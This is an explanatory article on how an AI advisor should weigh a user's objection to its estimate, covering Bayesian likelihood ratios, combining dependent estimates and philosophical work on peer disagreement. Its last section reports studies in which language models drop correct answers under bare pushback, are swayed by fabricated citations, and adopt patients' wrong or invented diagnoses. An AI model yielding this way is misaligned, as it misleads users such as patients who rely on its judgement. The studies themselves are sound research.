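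Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28–44% fewer human answers. But the machine alone was more accurate than the procedure on all six datasets. On five of them, people's answers correlated more closely with one another's than with the machine's. When two people tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence against the machine than the formula assumes.

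The manufacturer could use this procedure by asking a colleague who has not heard either estimate. The decision threshold is a sensible cutoff for turning the probabilities into yes-or-no answers. For the £5,000 standby parts, the threshold is 50%, so the advisor's 30% means no, the user's 70% means yes, and the colleague's answer decides. But the results from the six datasets suggest that the manufacturer should not expect the vote to improve on the advisor's answer if the advisor has a much better record than the two people.

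*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) models a person who has their own estimate and one from an AI of uncertain quality. The same mathematics applies if we swap the roles, so that an advisor with a known record receives an estimate from a user whose accuracy is unknown. The advisor first works out how much of the user's estimate it could have predicted from its own. The remainder is what the user adds, and the advisor moves its estimate by some fraction of that remainder.

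If the advisor knew exactly how the user's estimates relate to the truth, it could benefit from any new information in them. Without that knowledge, Byun and Wilder show that some fraction is certain to help on average if two conditions hold. The user's estimates must tend to rise and fall with the truth by at least some known amount, and the user's errors must not be positively correlated with the advisor's. If the errors may be positively correlated, there is a stricter condition:

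γ < δn.

Here γ is the largest possible covariance between the two parties' errors, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the user's estimates and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the advisor's estimates that is error. An accurate advisor has a small n, so even a modest tendency to share mistakes can break the guarantee. Considering the user's estimate might still help, but the advisor can no longer be sure that it will.

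The errors of people and models seem to be positively correlated. Byun and Wilder compared OpenAI's GPT-5 models with people on ForecastBench questions and on the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 on the experiments. They also tried prompts that asked the model to think differently from people, but only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation.

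The 0.96 figure probably overstates the problem. If an event with a true probability of 30% happens, everyone who gave a sensible forecast was too low, so some correlation is unavoidable. The human forecasts in this sample also had a mean squared error of 0.51, twice the error from answering 50% every time and far worse than the public's usual score on ForecastBench. The correlation for the survey experiments, which is lower but still positive, is therefore a safer guide.

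Combining two parties' judgments works better if someone can tell in advance which cases the stronger party will get wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI system and people recruited online check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by a language model. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the people, by majority vote, 80.6%. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where 62% or fewer of the runs agreed, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Giving those sentences to the people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the people could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict.

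The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these sentences, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone. An advisor could do something similar by making its estimate several times. If the answers for the shipment range from 15% to 60%, the user's view is more likely to help than if they all fall between 28% and 32%. That assumes the advisor's consistency is a good guide to its accuracy, as it was for the fact-checking system.

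How people work with the model may matter as well. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in which people forecast live questions from Polymarket. People without AI had a Brier score of 0.147 (lower is better), and the models alone averaged 0.055. Nine people who used a model to check their own initial guess scored 0.317, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Nine others, who reasoned back and forth with the model, scored 0.038, close to the market's 0.035. Judging by Ming's notes, these nine seem to have explored what might intervene or what the market had missed, while the model handled the data. But the groups were tiny, and Ming sorted people into them afterwards by how they had worked, so the people who reasoned with the model may just have been better forecasters.

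### Questions that bring out private information

The advisor can help the user spot what is missing by first saying what its estimate includes. It might say, "My 30% comes from this carrier's last 200 deliveries, up to the end of October. Has anything changed since then?" A user who hears only "30%" can't tell whether the estimate already accounts for a strike vote.

If the user says the port is in chaos, the advisor should ask what they have seen or heard themselves, and when. They may have spoken to the harbour office an hour ago, read a headline or remembered last month's delay. The call to the harbour office is close to a "broken leg", a decisive fact missing from the advisor's data. The advisor may have already read the headline, and last month's delay is probably in the log.

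Next, the advisor should check whether its data already includes the fact. Suppose the user says that this carrier is always late in December. If the 30% is based only on December deliveries, it already reflects this, and raising it would count the same fact twice. If it is based on deliveries from January to October, the user has pointed out a gap in the data. The advisor can often tell which is true from the dates in the log.

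The advisor should also ask whether the user knows anything that counts against their own estimate. Someone arguing for 70% will naturally mention the strike vote, but they may leave out that the carrier has moved the container to a ship that docks before the strike begins.

Finally, the advisor can ask what happened the last few times. The planners often adjusted their forecasts too far even when they were right about the direction, and Fildes and Goodwin recommend software that lets them look up similar past promotions. The manufacturer may remember five earlier calls of this kind from the port, four of which were followed by a late container. Five remembered cases are not many, and people remember the bad ones best, but the advisor can still use the five in its calculation.

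## How far an objection should move the number

When the user has explained why they disagree, the advisor has to turn the explanation into a new estimate. For a probability, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The calculation is easiest in odds, which divide the chance that an event happens by the chance that it does not. A 30% chance of lateness means odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. The rule is

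new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the shipment will be late, divided by its probability if the shipment will be on time. The new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

### Working from 30%

Some manufacturers call every estimate too low because they always expect trouble. They would object whether or not the ship was going to be late, so their objection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the estimate stays at 30%.

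Now suppose the user never gives reasons, but objects to 60% of the estimates for shipments that turn out late and 40% of those for shipments that arrive on time. The ratio of 60 to 40, or 1.5, raises the odds to 0.64 and the estimate to 39%.

News of a strike vote is stronger evidence. If such votes precede 20% of late shipments and 5% of on-time ones, the likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the odds to 1.71 and the estimate to 63%.

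A user may also make the same bare objection three times. Someone who has objected once will usually do so again whatever happens to the ship, so the repeats have a ratio of 1 and the estimate should stay at 39%. An advisor that multiplied the odds by 1.5 each time would reach 59%, nearly as high as the strike vote would justify. Counting both the strike vote and the complaint it prompted would be a similar mistake, giving a ratio of 6 and an estimate of 72%.

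Moving from 30% to the user's 70% requires a likelihood ratio of 5.4, so even the strike vote does not justify it. Moving to 50% requires a ratio of 2.3. An advisor who compromises there is treating the objection as considerably better evidence than this user's bare objections have been, even if the compromise feels like a neutral courtesy.

If a user's objections are evidence, so is their silence. The user who objects to 60% of the estimates for late shipments and 40% of the others is silent on 40% of the estimates for late shipments and 60% of the others. Silence therefore has a ratio of 0.67, which lowers the estimate from 30% to 22%. This user objects 46% of the time, and an estimate that is 39% after objections and 22% after silence averages the original 30%. If an advisor raises its estimates after objections but ignores silence, they will be too high on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia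 of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) makes the same point about agreement, which should usually raise our confidence if disagreement would have lowered it. All this assumes that the user read the estimate, and a silent user may not have.

### Seven kinds of objection

| Objection | Example | What it is worth | What the advisor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "Are you sure?" | Usually a ratio near 1 | Recheck once, and keep the estimate if nothing turns up |
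| A rival number | "Nearer 70%." | Depends on the user's record and starting point | Ask what moved them to that figure |
| Claimed expertise | "I've been a freight agent for twenty years." | More than a stranger's view, less than a proven expert's | Ask for a record, or for reasons an expert would have |
| A flaw in the reasoning | "Your log includes another carrier." | No ratio, because the old estimate was wrong | Correct the flaw and recalculate |
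| A new fact | "The dockworkers have voted to strike." | Often a large ratio | Check that the estimate does not already include it, then update |
| An unverified citation | "The port's website says there's a strike." | Less than the fact itself | Look it up, or give an estimate for each case |
| A change in the question | "I meant by the morning shift." | Nothing, for the original question | Answer the new question and leave the old estimate alone |

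A user's rival estimate is hard to interpret because it combines their evidence with their starting point. Suppose a phone call from the port has persuaded the user to say 70%. If they would otherwise have said 50% because they had no idea, the call multiplied their odds by 2.3. Multiplying the advisor's odds by the same ratio moves its estimate from 30% to 50%. But if the user started from an industry average of 10%, the call multiplied their odds by 21. Suppose the advisor also started at 10% and reached 30% because of this carrier's log. If the call and the log are independent evidence, the combined estimate is 90%, which is higher than either party's figure, so averaging the two could not produce it. It therefore helps to ask the user what they would have said before the call.

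The advisor should adopt the user's number unchanged only if the user knows everything it knows and judges well. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) calls such a person an "expert", and calls someone whose judgement we trust but who lacks some of our information a "guru". In Elga's example of a guru, a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain without knowing that Elga has secretly been seeding the clouds. Elga shouldn't adopt the 5%, but he should try to work out what the forecaster would say if she knew about the seeding. A freight agent who hasn't seen the manufacturer's delivery log is in the same position as the forecaster, and the advisor can show the agent the log and ask again.

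An objection from someone who claims expertise should move the estimate less than one from a known expert, because some claims are false. Suppose genuine agents call an estimate too low for 60% of late shipments and 20% of punctual ones, a ratio of 3, while people who falsely claim to be agents call it too low half the time in both cases. If 70% of those who make the claim are genuine, the ratio for an unchecked claim is about 2, which gives an estimate of 46% rather than 56%. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists five kinds of evidence that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed for telling who is an expert: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track record. In a conversation, the advisor can usually judge the person's arguments and ask about their track record, but it can seldom check their credentials.

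A flaw in the reasoning is different because it means the starting estimate was wrong. If the user points out that a third of the hall's wall area is glass, the advisor should recalculate and change its answer from 120 litres of paint to 80, not split the difference at 100. Correcting a flaw can also move the estimate further from the user's number. The 30% came from 60 late deliveries out of 200. If a manufacturer arguing for 70% notices that 20 of those late deliveries belonged to another carrier, the rate falls to 40 out of 180, or 22%.

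A user whose citation is unverified may have misread a notice or remembered last year's. Suppose a user who sees a real strike notice mentions it 90% of the time, and a user mentions one 5% of the time when there is none. A strike notice has a likelihood ratio of 4, but a user's report of one has a ratio of only 2.4, which raises the estimate to about 50%. Even a 5% error rate matters a lot here because real notices are rare. If the advisor checks the port's website and finds the notice, it can move to 63%. If there is no notice, it should move to 27%, slightly below its original estimate, because it has ruled out one possible cause of delay.

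### Where the ratio comes from

The multiplication is trivial. The hard part is deciding whether an objection deserves 1.5 or 4.

The best source for the ratio is a log of past disagreements that includes shipments that arrived on time. Users remember when they objected and were right, but the advisor also needs to know how often they objected and were wrong. If the log has few cases, the advisor should move the ratio closer to 1. For example, if the user objected in four of five cases where the shipment was late and one of five where it was on time, the raw ratio is 4. Adding two imaginary cases to each group, one with an objection and one without, changes the rates to 5/7 and 2/7 and lowers the ratio to 2.5.

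Even a large log can mislead if the objections only reflect something the advisor already knows. Consider a user who is nervous about December:

| Shipments | Late | Objections to late ones | On time | Objections to punctual ones | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 24 | 18 (75%) | 16 | 12 (75%) | 1 |
| Other months | 12 | 3 (25%) | 48 | 12 (25%) | 1 |
| All | 36 | 21 (58%) | 64 | 24 (38%) | 1.6 |

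The objections seem to predict lateness over the whole year, but they don't predict it within December or within the rest of the year. If the advisor's estimate already takes the month into account, the correct ratio is 1. The advisor should therefore compare shipments that it gave similar estimates.

Sometimes the advisor can calculate the new probability directly from the log. The manufacturer remembered five earlier calls from the port, four of them followed by a late container. If the advisor counts its 30% as ten shipments, three of them late, adding the five makes 7 out of 15, or 47%. If it counts the 30% as only two shipments, the result is 66%. The two results correspond to ratios of 2 and 4.5, so the estimate depends a good deal on how relevant the advisor thinks its general record is once the port has called.

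Where there is no log, the advisor can estimate how often it would hear the objection if the shipment were going to be late, and how often it would hear it if the shipment were going to be on time. The second estimate is easy to forget. Most ships due on Friday are still at sea on Wednesday, so hearing that this one is at sea on Wednesday is little evidence that it will be late.

A rough estimate of the ratio is often enough. The £5,000 standby parts are worth buying if the chance of lateness is above 50%, so an advisor starting from 30% only has to judge whether the ratio is above 2.3. If it puts the ratio for the strike vote between 3 and 8, it can recommend the parts without settling on a figure. If its range is 1.5 to 4, it should try to check the news before the manufacturer spends the money.

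### Quantities and shared errors

For quantities, the corresponding rule is to average the two estimates, weighting each by one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The standard deviation is roughly the typical size of an error. Suppose the advisor estimates that a hall needs 100 litres of paint, with a standard deviation of 10, and the user says 140, with a standard deviation of 30. The user's errors are typically three times as large, so the user's estimate gets one ninth as much weight. The combined estimate is 104 litres.

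A simple average would give 120. If the errors are independent, its standard deviation would be 15.8, which is worse than the advisor's own 10. The weighted estimate's would be 9.5, slightly better than the advisor's. A simple average beats the advisor's estimate alone only if the user's standard deviation is below about 17.

The calculation assumes that neither side tends to be too high or too low. If the user's past estimates have been 30 litres too high on average, the advisor should treat the 140 as 110 before combining it, which gives 101.

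It also assumes that their errors are unrelated. They may not be, for instance if both worked from the same floor plan and the plan has the wrong ceiling height. If a and u are the advisor's and the user's standard deviations and r is the correlation between their errors, the best weight on the user's number is

(a² − rau) ÷ (a² + u² − 2rau).

| Correlation between errors | Weight on the user | Combined estimate |
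|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 104 |
| 0.3 | 1.2% | 100.5 |
| ⅓ | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | −7% | 97 |

At a correlation of one third, the user's number adds nothing. In general, this happens when the correlation equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. Above that point, the user's number gets a negative weight, so the estimate moves away from it. This makes sense when a mistake in the plan pushes the advisor's estimate up a little and the user's up a lot, because a very high figure from the user then suggests that the advisor's is also too high.

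I doubt an advisor could explain this successfully to a customer, and it should rarely try, because it seldom knows the correlation well enough. If twenty past jobs show a correlation of 0.3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.66. Over that range, the formula gives combined estimates from 105 down to 94. Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) models such cases and finds that the result is quite sensitive to the dependence between the sources. A sensible rule is to set any negative weight to zero.

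In 1969, Bates and Granger proposed choosing weights from the size and correlation of past errors, using forecasts of the miles flown by airline passengers. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) revisits their example and the "combination puzzle", the finding that weights that should be optimal often do badly on new data. It proposes a correction that makes these weights competitive. Because of the puzzle, an advisor with only a few past errors to go on should be wary of finely tuned weights. Equal weights are a reasonable choice when two parties have similar records, but a poor one for the paint, where one party's errors are three times the other's.

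Shared errors also limit what a user gains by bringing in allies. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If n equally accurate people have errors that all correlate at r, they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. Suppose ten of the user's colleagues average 140 litres, each with a standard deviation of 30. If their errors are independent of one another's and of the advisor's, the combined estimate should rise to 121. If their errors correlate with one another's at 0.3, they are worth only 2.7 independent people, and the combined estimate is 109. However many colleagues the user recruits, they can never be worth more than 3.3. One person repeating the same number is the extreme case, with a correlation of 1, and is worth one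 person however often they say it.

The advisor should also check whether the gap between the two figures is larger than chance errors would plausibly produce. With standard deviations of 10 and 30 litres and independent errors, a difference of 40 litres is unremarkable. If both standard deviations were 10, a gap that large would occur in only about one in 200 jobs. A more likely explanation would then be that only one of the parties had allowed for a second coat of paint, and the advisor should ask about that before averaging the figures.

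### Why honest disagreement should not last

So far the advisor has treated the user's opinion much like an instrument reading. But the user can respond, and each can learn from the other's reaction. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a theorem about where this should end. If two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

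Intuitively, a rational person's estimate reflects what they know. If the manufacturer still says 70% after hearing the advisor's 30%, the advisor should infer that the manufacturer has strong evidence and raise its own figure. The manufacturer should reason the same way about the advisor. In a passage reproduced by Econlib, Cowen and Hanson describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

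Aumann's theorem describes the end of this process, and *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how two parties can get there. If they share a prior and each could have only finitely many different pieces of information, they will reach agreement by announcing their probabilities in turn and revising them. This may take many rounds, and they may repeat the same conflicting numbers until they agree in the last one.

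A repeated objection gives the advisor new information if the user would have backed down without good evidence. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives examples in which a speaker with particular information would have announced 0% or 100%, so by repeating 25% the speaker shows the listener that they don't have that information. The claim that repetition adds nothing still holds for a user who would say "nearer 70%" three times regardless of the evidence.

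Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also describe a "didactic" dialogue, in which a better-informed expert never moves while the other party's opinion changes repeatedly before matching the expert's. Keeping an estimate is therefore not irrational in itself. They prove that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a perfectly rational conversation, except that if one party claims certainty, the other must agree at once. This matches the odds rule, in which no finite ratio can move an estimate of 0% or 100%. An advisor should avoid both figures unless it has something close to a proof, and it shouldn't assume that a user who says "it'll definitely be late" is claiming to have that kind of evidence.

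The advisor and the user can also agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose the container will be on time only if the ship docks on the day the manufacturer has booked a lorry. The advisor knows that the ship docks on Thursday, and the user knows that the lorry is coming on Friday. Each thinks the day they don't know is equally likely to be Thursday or Friday, so both give a 50% chance of lateness. Comparing these estimates would not reveal the problem, but telling each other the days would show that the container will be late.

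Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) show that such cases are rare in theory. If manufacturers book lorries for Thursday 60% of the time, an advisor that knows the ship docks on Thursday will give a 40% chance of lateness, and one that knows it docks on Friday will give 60%. The user can then work out the day from the number, but only if they know what probability the advisor would give for each possible fact, and no ordinary user knows that about a language model.

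The other assumptions fail as well. An advisor trained on a vast amount of text and a manufacturer with experience of forty containers don't share a prior. Neither can be sure that the other is reasoning well, let alone that the other is sure of it. The theorem therefore doesn't require the advisor to keep talking until the two numbers match, but it does show that a lasting disagreement must have a cause, such as an unshared fact, a different starting point or a mistake in someone's reasoning. The advisor and the manufacturer will find that cause much faster by exchanging reasons than by exchanging percentages.

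### When both have seen the same evidence

Sometimes the advisor and the user have shared all their information and still disagree. Philosophers have debated this case mainly for "peers", people who are equally good at judging the question.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that because we all reason imperfectly, other people's disagreement is a chance to catch our errors. In his best-known example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen says each should become about equally confident in the two answers. This doesn't mean they should believe $44, which neither friend's arithmetic supports. Averaging is reasonable for estimates with scattered errors, but not for two conflicting calculations, at least one of which contains a mistake.

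Elga uses a horse race to argue for giving a peer's view equal weight. Suppose you and a friend are equally good judges of races, and you think Horse A won while your friend thinks Horse B did. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, the disagreement would give you some evidence that you were the better judge. After a long series of such races, you would be almost certain of it, without ever learning who won. Elga finds this absurd, and surely he is right. An advisor that was 70% confident in its own answer in each of 100 disputes would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, without checking a single outcome. It should lower its opinion of a user's judgement only after it has seen the outcomes.

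Under Elga's "equal weight view", your confidence that you are right in a disagreement should equal the probability you would have given to being right in a disagreement like this one before you thought about the disputed question. That probability can depend on the circumstances, so the two opinions don't always get equal weight. If you knew that your friend can't think straight in hot weather and would be the mistaken one in 80% of hot-weather disagreements, then on a hot day you should be 80% confident that your friend is mistaken.

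How absurd an answer seems can affect how much weight it deserves. If your share of a modest dinner comes to $28 and your friend says $280, you can reasonably favour your own answer, because people who produce wild answers have usually made a slip. If your friend finds your answer equally wild, you may lose that reason to favour it. This matters for an advisor because a user who knows the hall may immediately see that the advisor's figure is ten times too high.

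Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that splitting the difference ignores the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while a peer misreads it and says 80%. Splitting the difference moves both to 50%, but Kelly thinks the person who misread the evidence should move further.

His case of two people who are both wrong is more troubling. The evidence supports 30%, but one peer says 70% and the other 90%, so they split the difference and settle on 80%. If they reviewed their evidence together, they would see that it pointed the other way, yet under the equal weight view their agreement makes 80% reasonable. An advisor and a user who have both been swayed by the same alarming headlines could easily make the same mistake.

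Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, counts the other person's opinion alongside the original evidence. He compares a peer who forecasts rain with a machine that is right about rain 70% of the time. If the peer is equally reliable, their opinion deserves about as much weight as the machine's reading, and neither should override everything else you know. The odds rule also treats an objection as one piece of evidence, weighted by how reliable it is.

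Kelly thinks that people should take dissent into account even when they have judged the evidence correctly. He imagines a mathematician who proves a conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another, each of whom independently declares it unsound. Kelly accepts that the mathematician should become less confident, even though the proof is correct.

Kelly's view is hard to apply because a person who misread the evidence feels just as sure as one who read it correctly. Telling the advisor to follow the evidence doesn't help it find out whether it has misread it. Over many disagreements between true peers, each will be right about equally often, so an advisor that always favours its own reading will be overconfident. It can do better only if something distinguishes the cases it has read well from those it has read badly, as a second calculation by a different method might. On Elga's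 view, that calculation can count because having double-checked when the other person has not is a relevant circumstance. On Kelly's view, it can count because it is a better look at the evidence.

### An advisor and a user who are not equals

An advisor and its user will seldom be peers, but Elga's rule can still be used. Under the rule, the advisor's new estimate is the share of shipments that are late when it says about 30% and this user says about 70%, which can be counted from a log. If 16 out of 40 such shipments were late, the new estimate is 40%. If the user is a freight agent, the count might be 28 out of 40, and the advisor should then adopt the agent's 70%. The count allows for bias, shared errors and differences in skill. A plain average would have given 50% in both cases. *What is the “equal weight view”?* (Jehle and Fitelson, 2009) shows that the most obvious ways of making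 equal weight precise are untenable on Bayesian grounds, so Elga's conditional version is the one worth using.

The advisor needs this count even if it knows both sides' overall accuracy, because overall accuracy doesn't show who is usually right when they disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two students, Janice and Danny, with the same grades in mathematics. When their answers differ, each is right 40% of the time and both are wrong the other 20%. Two other people might be equally accurate overall, but one of them might be right in nearly all their disagreements about a particular topic. It is also easy to overlook that both may be wrong. If one estimate is 100 litres and the other is 140, the hall may need 170.

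On Kelly's view, the advisor should also look beyond the count. The 40% is an average over 40 shipments, some of which the advisor had judged well and others badly. If a fresh calculation from the log confirms the 30%, and past estimates that passed such a check were more accurate, the advisor can stay closer to 30%. If it finds that someone recorded several late deliveries as on time, it should recalculate, even if the new estimate goes past the user's figure.

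The advisor must also avoid counting the shared log twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Kelly's earlier argument that a belief formed from a body of evidence is not additional evidence for the same conclusion. If the user read only the same log, their 70% is mainly a reason to suspect that the advisor misread it, and that reason mostly disappears once the advisor has checked its reading thoroughly. But the freight agent's 70% also draws on twenty years of other shipments, which the advisor can't account for by rechecking the log.

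Often the advisor doesn't know how good the user's judgment is. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests treating such cases like disagreements between peers, since neither party has reason to think itself better placed. That seems right for two strangers, but an advisor that has talked to thousands of users can do better. It can start from how often users were right in similar disagreements and adjust as it learns about this user.

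Some philosophers argue that each side may stand firm because it has private evidence, such as an insight it can't put into words. Feldman replied that the other side has private evidence too. In his example, two people with equally good eyesight look out at a university quad, and one sees the dean standing there while the other sees nobody. Neither can share their experience with the other, and each should become much less sure. A language model can't lay out everything in its training that led it to 30%, and the manufacturer can't lay out everything they have learned from forty containers. The advisor shouldn't discount the user's hunch, or protect its own, merely because the hunch can't be explained. The only fair way to compare the two hunches is by the user's and the advisor's past results.

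## How language models go wrong when challenged

An advisor that followed the odds rule would change its estimate only as much as the evidence in an objection warranted. Language models often change theirs much more, but they also sometimes ignore good evidence, and the same model can make both mistakes.

### Early tests

In 2023, Laban and colleagues challenged models' answers in the FlipFlop experiment. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models often abandoned a correct answer after a brief challenge. We also need to know how models respond to good corrections, because a model that never changed an answer would never give in to pressure but would be useless to a manufacturer who had just received new information from the port.

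In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) put 500 algebra questions and 500 medical questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then told each model that its answer was wrong, arguing for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The models changed their answers in 58.2% of cases, going from wrong to right in 43.5% and from right to wrong in 14.7%.

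Fanous and colleagues call all of these changes sycophantic, but that label is too broad, because a model that rechecks its algebra and finds a slip is correcting an error. Their figures also don't show that the models were better at accepting good corrections than at resisting bad ones. Both figures are shares of all the answers, so they depend on how often the first answer was wrong. If 60% of first answers were wrong, the models accepted 73% of the good corrections and 37% of the bad ones. If 80% were wrong, they accepted 54% of the good corrections and 73% of the bad ones.

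The objections came in four strengths. The weakest only said that the answer was wrong. The stronger ones added, in turn, a claim to authority, a justification, and a citation with an abstract, which a small language model had made up. The plain contradictions produced the most helpful changes, while the fake citations produced the most harmful changes and the fewest helpful ones. An unverified citation should count for less than the fact it reports, but these models seem to have been easily swayed by scholarly references.

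### How one model can be stubborn and oversensitive

To tell whether a model has changed its answer too readily, we need to know how sure it was and how good the opposing evidence was. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured the first and controlled the second:

1. The model answers a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers read its confidence from the probabilities it gives the two options.
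2. A second prompt either shows the model its first answer or replaces the answer with "xx".
3. The same prompt says what a second language model answered and how accurate that model is, from 50% to 100%. The second model agrees, disagrees or has its answer blanked out.
4. The first model gives a final answer, and the researchers read its confidence again.

The second model did not exist, so the researchers could choose its answers and its accuracy. Hiding the first answer would be impossible with people, who remember what they said. The main results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions under each combination of conditions. This is how often it changed its answer:

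| Second model's answer | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0% | about 12% |
| Agrees | 0% | almost 0% |
| Disagrees | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

The 12% is how often the answer changes by chance when the model gets no advice and can't see its earlier answer. Showing the model that answer removed those changes and more than halved the changes after disagreement. It also made the model overconfident, by about 21 percentage points when it got no advice.

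Gemma also gave disagreement far too much weight. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer, and a second model that is right 70% of the time disagrees. Gemma's odds of being right fall from 4 to 1.7, so it should be 63% sure and keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far after disagreement as it should have under Bayes' rule. In this example, a shift that large would take Gemma from 80% to 37%, and it would switch answers. After agreement, its confidence moved only 1.1 times as far as it should have, which would take it from 80% to 91% instead of 90%.

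The researchers also worked out how confident Gemma had to be to keep a hidden answer more than half the time after the second model disagreed. On a question with two options, Gemma should keep its answer whenever its confidence is higher than the second model's accuracy.

| Second model's accuracy | Confidence needed to justify keeping the answer | Confidence at which Gemma usually kept it |
|---|---|---|
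| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the strangest because Gemma usually switched its answer unless it was at least 77% sure, even though the source disagreeing with it was right only half the time. On a two-option question, that is no better than chance, so the disagreement should have had no effect.

Gemma was therefore stubborn because seeing its own answer raised its confidence, and oversensitive because disagreement lowered its confidence too much. When both happened, the effects partly cancelled out, and Gemma ended about 9 points overconfident on average. With its answer hidden, it ended 30 points underconfident after disagreement. The first answer stays visible in an ordinary conversation, so both effects apply when a user disagrees. Even though they partly cancel on average, a user may still find that the advisor holds too firmly to one estimate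 and gives up another too easily.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying its earlier answer. On a very easy task, they showed it a wrong answer labeled as its own. It changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it was still processing the question. When the visible answer was attributed to a different model, Gemma's tendency to stick with it disappeared. The effect seems to be a tendency to stay consistent with its own answers. Simple deference doesn't explain the oversensitivity to disagreement either, because a model that merely deferred would also have given too much weight to agreement.

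GPT-4o showed both faults, and o1-preview was also more reluctant to change an answer it could see, but these models are now old. The advice also came from another program, and an annoyed customer may have more or less influence.

The experiment also shows why a count of changed answers can mislead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that such a count mixes how much an objection influences a model with how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose two models both treat "that's wrong" as evidence against their answers with a likelihood ratio of 4. One starts 90% confident, falls to 69% and keeps its answer. The other starts at 70%, falls to 37% and switches. The count records only one change, although both models gave the objection the same weight.

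One way to allow for this is to test models only on what they clearly know. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly even when the options are swapped. On these questions, objections that gave no reasons changed 0.8% of Gemma 2 9B's answers, 10.7% of Mistral 7B's and 38.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's. The rates vary widely even though all three are small, older models of similar size.

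### When a patient disputes the diagnosis

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases with known diagnoses. Each model read the case in the patient's words and ranked its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient, played by another language model, then spent three turns arguing for a belief about what was wrong. The patient added no symptoms or test results, so the clinical evidence stayed the same.

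The researchers varied how wrong the patient was. The patient might believe the diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome". In some conversations, the patient was right.

When the patient proposed a close alternative, the models moved it to the top of their list in 32.1% of conversations. Across close, unrelated and invented diseases combined, they moved the patient's suggestion to the top in 23.2% of conversations and switched to a third diagnosis in another 19.5%, so the leading diagnosis changed in 42.7%. Gemma 3 27B adopted the invented disease half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 2.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never.

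The models were most likely to adopt a patient's belief when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had long dismissed. They did so in 43.0% of these conversations, compared with 12.6–21.9% for patients who cited websites, feared the model's diagnosis or quoted other AI systems.

Two other patients named no diagnosis. One asked friendly practical questions, and the other expressed vague doubt, such as "Are you sure?" The table shows how often each model's leading diagnosis changed. The last column shows how much each model's accuracy on the exam-style cases fell when patients proposed a close alternative diagnosis.

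| Model | Friendly questions | Vague doubt | Close wrong diagnosis | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 48% | 30% | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 6% | 43% | 34% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9% | 48% | 40% | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20% | 63% | 42% | 12 |
| MedGemma 27B | 5% | 41% | 48% | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 76% | 59% | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 79% | 65% | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6% | 92% | 79% | 32 |
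| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 95% | 80% | 22 |

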